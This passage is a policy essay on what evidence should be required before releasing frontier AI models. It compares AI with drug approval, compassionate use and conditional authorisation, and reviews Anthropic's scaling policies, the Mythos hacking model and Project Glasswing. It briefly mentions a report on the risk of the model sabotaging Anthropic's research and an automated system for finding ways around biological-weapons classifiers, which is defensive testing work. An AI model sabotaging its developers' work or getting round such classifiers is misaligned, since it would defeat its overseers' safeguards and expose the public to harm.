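An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows whether the 10% is right. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they are not. No AI model has caused a catastrophe, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the odds. Carpenter and Ezell share this doubt, and an invented figure may look more scientific than it is.

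The decision-maker may not need an exact figure. In the example, full release has a net benefit when the estimate is below 5%, and restricted release has one when it is below 13.3%. If informed people's estimates all lie between 6% and 12%, they can disagree about the number and still agree to a restricted release. But if their estimates run from 1% to 30%, the arithmetic does not settle which option to choose.

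A worst-case rule uses no probabilities; the decision-maker picks the option whose worst result is least bad. With the invented numbers, the worst result is −19 for full release, −2.6 for restricted release and 0 for withholding, so the decision-maker withholds. A related rule is to pick the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the result the best option would have given. The maximum regret is 19 for full release, 2.6 for restricted release and 1 for withholding, so the decision-maker again withholds.

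Rules that judge each option by its worst case guard against overconfidence, but they ignore how unlikely that case is. They would forbid release even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. No number of clean tests would change the answer, because tests can lower the chance of danger but not to zero. Withholding a model also has a worst case. If the model would have found a flaw in a hospital network before criminals did, withholding it has negative value. When both options could end in disaster, the rules may favour either one, depending on which disasters the decision-makers consider.

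The precautionary principle is often milder than this. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This lets an authority act before it has proof of harm, but it does not require a ban. Because the measures must be cost-effective, the authority still has to weigh costs against benefits to some extent.

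A worst-case approach can still allow limited experimentation. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a regulator that does not know how a developer will learn about a risky technology. They look for the rule that works best under the least favourable way of learning. That rule can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research and development combined with a hard limit on experimentation. They compare it to a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new products on a small scale under supervision.

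### Different standards for different diseases

Drug regulators have much better data than people deciding whether to release frontier AI on the harm done by approving something they should have rejected, or rejecting something they should have approved. By convention, a US drug trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. A stricter threshold lets fewer ineffective drugs through, but it also misses more drugs that work unless the trial enrols more patients.

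In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculate the threshold that would minimise the expected harm to patients. They use data from the US Burden of Disease Study 2010 to weigh the side effects of wrongly approved treatments against the harm of leaving a disease untreated when an effective treatment is wrongly refused. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy, the best threshold in an earlier version of the study was 27.9%, about 11 times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was below 2.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient. A later analysis that took account of patients' attitudes to risk found a best threshold of 3.2% for a hypothetical trial of a heart-failure device.

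A dying patient loses little if a drug fails but a great deal if a good drug arrives too late, so it is reasonable to accept weaker evidence for drugs that treat fatal diseases than for others. A single threshold is easier to apply and harder for companies to dispute, but it will be too strict for some patients and too lenient for others.

As with drugs, the standard of proof for AI should vary with the use. Letting hospitals' security teams use a strong hacking model might require less evidence than releasing it to everyone. But desperate need is a weaker reason to lower the standard for a dangerous AI model than for a cancer drug, because patients bear most of the drug's risk themselves and can consent to it, while much of the harm from the model would fall on people who never used it.

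### How companies respond to the standard

The worked example treats the 10% share of dangerous models as fixed, which assumes that the standard of proof doesn't affect which products companies submit. Stephen Bates, Michael Jordan, Michael Sklar and Jake Soloff drop that assumption in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022). They model a regulator that sees only the trial results and a company that knows more about its own drug. In their model, a lower standard of evidence encourages the company to run trials of drugs that are less likely to work.

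Suppose a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If an approved drug earns $100 million, a company that tests a useless one loses $5 million on average (0.05 × $100 million − $10 million). If an approved drug earns $1 billion, the company makes $40 million on average, so it will run the trial even if it knows the drug is useless. To discourage companies from testing bad products, the chance that a bad product passes has to be lower than the cost of the test divided by the earnings from approval.

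This condition is hard to meet for frontier AI. If an evaluation costs $10 million and the model would earn $1 billion, the test must pass no more than 1% of dangerous models, compared with 30% in the worked example. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation also deter developers, so the true requirement is probably less strict. Still, the more a model is worth, the less a regulator can rely on its developer to hold it back when its safety is in doubt.

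Retesting makes the problem worse. If a developer can take the invented test three times and report only a pass, a dangerous model passes 66% of the time. The chance that a model with a reported pass is dangerous rises from 3.6% to 6.8%, and the average value of release falls from +0.29 to −0.36. A regulator therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran.

In *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani model how much testing a company does. The company pays for research, and both it and the regulator see the results as they arrive. Each result raises or lowers the estimated chance that the product is good. The company continues until the estimate is high enough for approval or too low to justify paying for more research. A higher standard for approval makes the company do more research before it can succeed, but also makes it give up sooner on products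 that start badly.

Some invented numbers show both effects. If q is the starting chance that the model is safe, S the level needed for approval and s the level at which the company gives up, the chance of approval is (q − s)/(S − s). This follows because good and bad news must balance on average, as long as the evidence arrives in small steps. With q at 90% and the earlier benefit and harm:

| Confidence needed for approval | Company gives up at | Chance of approval | Dangerous share of approved models | Average value per model |
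|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 80% | 5% | 0 |
| 99% | 80% | 53% | 1% | +0.42 |
| 99.9% | 89% | 9% | 0.1% | +0.09 |

The first row is surprising because the simple arithmetic recommended a 95% standard. If a regulator approves as soon as the expected gain reaches zero, the company stops testing at that point, and the public gains nothing on average. A regulator that can commit to a standard in advance should set a higher one. But if the standard is too high, companies abandon most of their safe products. Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research is expensive enough, society is better off giving the company more control over the process.

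### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic has had to choose such a standard for itself. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help substantially with biological weapons, the company would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

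Anthropic's scaling policy originally relied on tests specified in advance. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company replaced this approach in October 2024 with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. That put the burden of proof on Anthropic's own evaluators. If they could not show this, the company had to act as though the model might be above the threshold.

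In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards included programs called classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

The arithmetic supports this kind of precaution when safeguards reduce the benefit only slightly. Suppose they reduce it from 1 to 0.95 and prevent four-fifths of the harm of 20. They are worth applying whenever p × 16 is more than 0.05, which means a chance of danger above about 0.3%. Withholding the model altogether is worthwhile only if that chance is above 5%. A developer can therefore add safeguards on evidence much too weak to justify refusing release.

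Anthropic did something similar in February 2026 with a threshold for automating its own research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

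### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post announcing the change.

Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected, and the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but being unable to rule out a crossing is less persuasive than a clear result.

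The political climate had also turned against regulation, and the safeguards for stronger models looked too demanding for one company. Anthropic had been able to meet the ASL-3 standard, but it might not be able to meet the next levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

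A collective action problem underlay all this. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. In the worked example, suppose a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, so that 15 of the 20 units of harm will happen anyway. A developer that releases its own model then adds only 5 units, and release is worth 1 − 0.10 × 5 = +0.5 instead of −1. But every developer can make the same calculation about the others. Each then has a reason to release, and the full harm of 20 is possible even though no company would have accepted it alone.

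Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps at least the ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous capabilities, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, but does not commit to doing so alone. Anthropic will hold itself to that standard in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors:

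- If it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the argument, it will delay as needed to match their protection.
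- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The company also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It promised a public list of safety goals too, which it describes as non-binding. If the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. If a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and the report leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk, an outside expert must review it.

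### Criticism of the new policy

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, compare the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and argue that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that commitment would have brought public scrutiny, while pausing would have been a believable warning because it was costly. Reporting a high risk and then justifying deployment would attract less attention. Other companies that copied the original policy may now weaken theirs without adding Anthropic's new reports. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

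The old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for failing to correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

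They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is Wagner's problem of rewarded ignorance inside a single company. Removing those consequences makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, but they were much of what the admission was supposed to achieve.

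The phrase "strong argument" is another weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and says that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, the developer both sets the standard of proof and judges whether it has met that standard.

### A threshold met by forecast

A close case soon arose under the new policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI has automated much of the work. If the resources and methods behind a model normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would bring two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement.

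In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's wider assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters for safety, but any rule with a sharp threshold will produce disputes like this.

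On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. There is a good reason to allow forecasts, since benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic had acknowledged that it had previously failed to spot one in time. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner notes that Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models and did not say in the filing how much acceleration it expected or when.

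Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to carry out its own planned measures, such as keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats, but it did not require the company to stop. Anthropic had already finished one of these measures, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the system in October, ahead of a January 2027 target. The system was meant to match or beat the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws, and Anthropic itself judged that it did.

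Many critics thought Anthropic was still taking too much risk. On 18 November, the day before the company first sold shares to the public, the non-profit Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the dangers of Anthropic's AI development. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates, according to the centre's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate, even if its policy did not require a pause. Amodei still considers halting AI development neither feasible nor desirable, and presents the company's recent steps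 as voluntary.

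## Giving selected users access before the evidence is in

A company that withholds a model from the public can still give it to a few users. In the worked example, restricted release did better than full release or no release, but only because the invented figures assumed that the selected users would benefit a good deal and that the developer could contain most of the harm. Drug regulators have for decades allowed a similar arrangement called compassionate use, in which patients with no alternative take a drug the regulator has not yet approved.

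### How compassionate use works

US law calls compassionate use expanded access. Its purpose is to treat a patient, whereas the purpose of a clinical trial is to learn about a drug. Poddar, in *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use*, lists four conditions that every request to the FDA must meet:

- the patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease;
- no comparable or satisfactory treatment is available;
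- the possible benefit justifies the possible risk;
- supplying the drug will not interfere with its development, including the trials meant to support approval.

To request a drug for a single patient, the patient's doctor first asks the company for it. The company can refuse, and the FDA cannot overrule it. If the company agrees, the doctor usually applies to the FDA on a short form. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US, checks that the plan protects the patient's rights and welfare and that the patient has given informed consent. Treatment can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or earlier if the agency agrees. In an emergency, the doctor can get permission by telephone and start at once, but must send the paperwork within 15 working days and notify the ethics board within five working days of starting treatment.

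The doctor or company must report serious and unexpected side effects during treatment and send the FDA a written summary of the results when treatment ends. Treatment that lasts a year or more also requires an annual report. The FDA allows access for large groups of patients only if a controlled trial to support approval is under way, or if the trials are complete and the company is actively seeking approval.

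The FDA almost always agrees to requests for single patients. The earlier figures below come from testimony by Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, which FactCheck.org quotes in *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026). The later ones come from the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*.

| Fiscal years | Requests for one patient | Allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
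| 2010–2015, all | 7,176 | 7,110 | 99.1% |
| 2019–2023, non-emergency | 6,229 | 6,111 | 98.1% |
| 2019–2023, emergency | 11,735 | 11,695 | 99.7% |

More than half of the later emergency requests reached the FDA's biologics centre in fiscal year 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began. In the earlier period, the agency took a median of four days to handle a non-emergency request.

These figures leave out patients whom companies turned down before the FDA saw a request. Lurie says companies refuse far more often than the agency does. The FDA's review is still useful even with a 99% approval rate. Alison Bateman-House, who studies compassionate use at New York University, points out that the agency can use confidential data from trials and other patients to make a company change a treatment plan before approving it. A doctor might not know, for example, that the proposed dose had harmed someone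 in an unpublished trial.

### A dying patient's claim to take the risk

The Abigail Alliance, a group of terminally ill patients and their supporters, thought these exceptions were too narrow. In 2003 it asked the FDA to let companies sell some experimental drugs after Phase I, the first safety trial, which usually involves 20 to 80 people. The group accepted long trials for patients who had other options, but argued that the delay could be fatal for those who had none. The FDA had already responded to similar proposals by pointing out that most experimental cancer drugs can have lethal side effects. It thought patients needed a reasonable estimate of such risks before they could choose.

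The Alliance then sued, claiming that the US Constitution protects a terminally ill patient's access to these drugs. A panel of the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2006, but the full court reheard the case and ruled against the patients eight to two. The majority opinion in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007) applied a Supreme Court test under which an unwritten right is fundamental only if it is deeply rooted in the country's history and traditions.

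The patients argued that until 1962 the government had left doctors to judge whether drugs worked. The majority replied that American governments had regulated drug safety since colonial times, and that passing Phase I does not prove a drug safe. It added that a past lack of regulation does not create a right to be free of regulation, because by that reasoning drivers could claim a right to ignore speed limits.

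The patients also compared themselves to people fighting off an attacker, who may take enormous risks to survive. The majority answered that self-defence covers reasonable force needed to stop a danger, whereas nobody knows in advance whether an untested drug will help. It cited an estimate that only 5% of cancer drugs that enter trials win approval. Finally, the patients invoked the right to refuse life-saving treatment, arguing that if the law lets people starve themselves to death, it should let them fight for their lives. The majority replied that this right protects people from forced treatment and does not entitle anyone to a product that might kill them.

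Once the majority had decided that no fundamental right was at stake, the FDA needed only a rational reason for its policy. Protecting patients from potentially toxic drugs with unknown benefits met that standard.

Judge Rogers, in dissent, described the right as one to try to save one's own life. Rogers wrote that an experimental drug might not save a patient but was necessary if nothing else was left. Rogers would have sent the case back to a lower court and required the FDA to show a compelling reason for refusing access, rather than granting access immediately. The judges therefore disagreed partly about the burden of proof, which the majority put on the patients and Rogers would have put on the FDA.

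The patients' moral argument is stronger than their legal one. It is hard to see why an official should decide for a dying person whether a 5% chance is worth a more painful death. But consent means less when nobody knows the risks, and sellers of useless drugs can exploit desperate people. Selling drugs early can also hurt later patients, who need the trials to finish.

### Right to Try

The court had invited the patients to take their case to Congress, and in 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act. Forty states had already passed similar laws. Some supporters mainly wanted to remove the government from a patient's choice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Right to Try* (2018). The Act covers patients with a life-threatening disease who have exhausted approved treatments and cannot take part in a trial. They need no FDA approval or ethics board oversight to take a drug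 that has completed Phase I, although the company can still refuse to supply it.

Few companies have used the Right to Try Act. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* records its use for 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The FDA does not publish the number of patients. President Trump has claimed that the Act saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this. In a survey of 238 community cancer doctors, 46% had tried to get drugs through compassionate use and 14% had tried through Right to Try.

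A plausible explanation from Bateman-House is that a company that wants the FDA to approve its drug has little reason to avoid the agency beforehand. The Act removed a step at which hardly anyone failed, and companies can still refuse to provide a drug. Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the Act but now says it failed, though he credits it with making compassionate use better known and pushing the FDA to simplify its application.

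### Why early access teaches so little

Patients who get a drug through compassionate use have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell what the drug did. Suppose 100 patients ask for a drug that has no effect, and 40 of them would live another year with or without it. Twenty die while waiting for the company and the FDA to respond. Of the 80 who take the drug, 40 survive the year. That is 50% of those treated, compared with 40% of the whole group, so the drug appears to help. A trial avoids this error by randomly assigning patients to the drug or another treatment and counting survival from the same point in both groups.

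Side effects are just as hard to interpret, since very ill patients often get worse anyway. Some manufacturers fear that a death during compassionate use will hurt their chances of approval. Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access* reports that GAO found only two cases in which such events had led the FDA to halt a trial. According to Citeline, the FDA has acknowledged that compassionate-use data rarely change its approval decisions, though they can add to what it knows about safety after approval. The Right to Try law also limits how the agency can use patients' outcomes, and the agency did not use them in assessing any of the drugs reported so far.

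Early access can also make better evidence harder to get. Patients in a randomised trial may receive a placebo or an older treatment, so those who could be certain of getting the new drug elsewhere would have less reason to join. A trial that needs 200 patients and recruits 20 a month fills up in ten months. If half of those patients get the drug elsewhere, recruitment takes 20 months, which delays the result for everyone waiting for it. The rule against interfering with development exists to prevent this. It is unclear how many patients would leave trials without the rule.

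### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public because it had not yet developed safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

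Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that could use it for defence. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay. Partners would share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

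In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), although the Financial Times reported that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

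A week later Anthropic offered existing users an upgrade to Mythos 5 and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. The government forced Anthropic to suspend both models later that month, but after they returned the company continued to widen access. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three access tiers, each permitting different tasks. Individuals, such as independent researchers, can apply only for the tier that covers defensive work like analysing malware and checking reported flaws. Teams that test systems by attacking them, with the owner's permission, need a higher tier. Biologists can apply for Mythos 5.2, the current version, through a separate programme.

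### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The US government played a much larger part in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June 2026, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The government was still developing its framework for testing models.

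OpenAI agreed. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which leaves open who chose them. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the government selected the users, who could also use versions of the models with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default because it would keep the best tools from cyber defenders and other users who need them.

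The restriction lasted about two weeks. By 8 July the White House had cleared a general release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The limited release therefore mainly gave the government time for its review, whereas Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start.

### What the evidence on Mythos showed

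The value of that head start depends on how far Mythos Preview surpassed earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It treated finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs.

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models about equal, partly because they used results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or from saturated benchmarks. Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in exploits was real and large.

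The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also given its partners a lot of free computing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked data-transfer software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. The model's main practical advantages may have been fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

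Like compassionate use, Glasswing lacked a comparison group. Anthropic could have given some partners an older model with an equal budget for a few weeks, or had both models search the same code. Either comparison would have helped separate the effect of the model from that of the money, and the partners would have lost less than a dying patient can lose by receiving a placebo.

The programme could not show how criminals would use the model either. Anthropic had chosen organisations with good reasons to behave well, so months without misuse would provide little evidence that a public release was safe.

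### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The moral case for compassionate use rests on consent to a personal risk, but a model's users also put other people at risk. An electricity company that uses Mythos to test its network puts its customers at risk, and potentially anyone whose software contains the flaws Mythos finds. None of them have agreed to this. Even the dissent in *Abigail Alliance* would not support the company's claim, since it was based on a person's right to try to save their own life.

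The risk to others also grows with the number of users. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its access, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of n organisations does so is

1 − 0.999^n

This is about 5% for 50 organisations and 18% for 200.

Selective access could also be justified without consent. Defenders may need a dangerous model because attackers will soon have something similar. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast was right, withholding the model from everyone would have left hospitals and power companies with less time to prepare. The people exposed to the risk would also benefit, because they use the software that the defenders repair.

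This argument is strongest when the defenders can act on what they find. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic described checking, reporting and fixing them as the new bottleneck. Attackers can still exploit flaws that partners have found but not fixed, and a list of them would be valuable to a thief. The argument also requires something like the medical rule that a patient must have no comparable alternative. If an older public model with a larger budget would find most of the same flaws, the case for giving selected users the more dangerous model is weaker.

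Early access also gives the selected users an advantage over their competitors. A security company that has it can find flaws and build products that its rivals cannot match. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Drug companies have similar power over patients who seek early access, but US law requires them to publish a policy with a contact, the procedure for requesting access and the general criteria for judging requests.

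If the government chooses the users instead, it may favour its friends, as Crews feared when the June executive order introduced "trusted partners". Anthropic has suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might eventually run large security projects of this kind. That body could also select participants, though it would need people who understand both the models and the systems the models are meant to protect.

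### Terms for a restricted release

Eligibility for a restricted release should depend on what an applicant could protect with the model and whether the applicant can keep its access secure. Anthropic considered both in June. The developer should publish the criteria and give reasons when it refuses an applicant. It can keep some participants' names secret if publishing them would attract attackers, but an outside body should then see the full list. Small open-source projects need particular attention, because large companies may depend on code maintained by a few volunteers who have no time to lobby for access.

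The terms should also state which tasks each user may perform and on whose systems. A hospital may need help analysing an attack but not a tool that writes new exploits. Anthropic's tiers apply this idea, but they still depend on the company noticing when a user goes beyond the permitted work.

That requires logs. Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety. However, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that some customers whose data the company did not previously retain can keep that arrangement until it introduces a system that monitors data stored on the customer's side. Customers have good reason to want this, since the logs may contain details of flaws in their networks. But an intrusion can go unnoticed for months, so 30 days may be too short for an investigation. Customers could keep encrypted records for longer and release them only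 after a serious incident.

Users should have to report misuse, stolen credentials and dangerous behaviour by the model to the developer and an outside authority within a fixed time. They may hide problems if they expect to lose access for reporting them, much as drug companies worry about deaths during compassionate use. The terms of access should therefore punish hiding a problem more severely than honestly reporting a mistake. A final summary from each user, like the one doctors send the FDA, would also record cases where the model didn't help.

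Every restricted release needs an end date. Otherwise it can continue long after rivals have released similar models, or quietly become a general release as the list of users grows. On that date, the developer should have to publish a decision to widen access, renew the restricted release for a stated reason, or end it.

The developer should also write down in advance what it hopes to learn and which result would change its decision. For a hacking model, the developer might compare how many serious flaws users fix with the new model and with an older one on the same budget. Before a public release, it would also need to hire skilled attackers to test the safeguards, because vetted defenders have little reason to try to break them.

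## Approving conditionally on indirect evidence

When a restricted release is due to end, the developer may want to open the model to everyone even though nobody has measured the risk directly. The decision-maker then has to decide whether to accept indirect evidence, which measures something other than the outcome that matters, and whether to attach conditions to the permission, such as limits on use or a deadline for finishing a study.

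Regulators do not always attach conditions when they accept indirect evidence. The FDA gives ordinary approval to drugs that lower blood pressure without waiting for evidence that each one prevents strokes, because many earlier trials have linked lower blood pressure to fewer strokes. Conditional approval is for cases where the link is weaker. The regulator accepts the indirect evidence for now, and the company takes on duties meant to replace it with better evidence.

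### Accelerated approval in the United States

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying before trials of new drugs could finish. To qualify, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and generally offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company must also show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters because it is available sooner. For example, tumour shrinkage can stand in for survival. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.

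This lowers the standard of proof only for whether changing the surrogate helps patients. The company still needs substantial evidence that the drug changes the surrogate, just as it would otherwise need substantial evidence that the drug helps patients.

In return, the company normally has to run a confirmatory study. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that the study be under way before approval, and the company must report its progress about every six months. If the study fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval through a faster procedure than usual. Many of these studies have finished late.

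### Annual renewal in Europe

The European Union's version, conditional marketing authorisation, dates from 2006 and covers medicines for serious diseases, rare diseases and emergencies. An applicant with incomplete clinical data must meet four tests:

- on the data so far, the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks;
- the company will probably be able to supply complete data later;
- the medicine meets an unmet medical need;
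- the benefit of having the medicine now outweighs the risk from the missing data.

The second test rules out products for which nobody could run the missing study.

A European conditional authorisation lasts one year, and the product leaves the market unless the company applies for renewal and the authority grants it. US accelerated approval continues until somebody ends it.

Renewal can still become routine. Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received a conditional authorisation in 2014. Later trials did not confirm that it worked, and in 2023 the European regulator's experts recommended against another renewal. The company contested this, and the European Commission did not end the authorisation until March 2025, more than ten years after granting it.

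### Authorisation in an emergency

US law accepts even weaker evidence in a declared emergency. The FDA may authorise an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, if the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and if no adequate approved alternative is available.

On 28 March 2020 the FDA used this power to let hospitals give stockpiled hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two related malaria drugs, to COVID-19 patients who were unable to join a trial. Hydroxychloroquine had slowed the virus in laboratory cells, and a small French study without random assignment had reported that patients who took it cleared the virus sooner. Both studies measured the drug's effect on the virus as a surrogate for recovery.

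On 5 June the investigators for RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that 25.7% of the 1,542 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who received usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a worthwhile reduction in deaths. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after issuing it.

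The mistake was short-lived because a randomised trial was already running in another country. The authorisation did not produce the evidence that corrected the mistake. An authority that releases something in an emergency therefore needs to check that a decisive study is running somewhere, or start one.

### When a human trial would be unethical

No ethics board would let researchers infect volunteers with smallpox or expose them to nerve gas. In 2002 the FDA adopted the Animal Rule, which lets a company prove in animals that a drug for such threats works. The company must still test the drug's safety in people, and the animal evidence must meet four conditions:

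- scientists understand reasonably well how the poison or germ does its damage and how the drug prevents it;
- the drug works in more than one species, unless a single species is a well-established model for people;
- the animal result corresponds to the benefit sought in people, usually survival;
- data on how the body absorbs and responds to the drug allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

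The company must also plan to study the drug in people if an outbreak or attack ever makes that possible.

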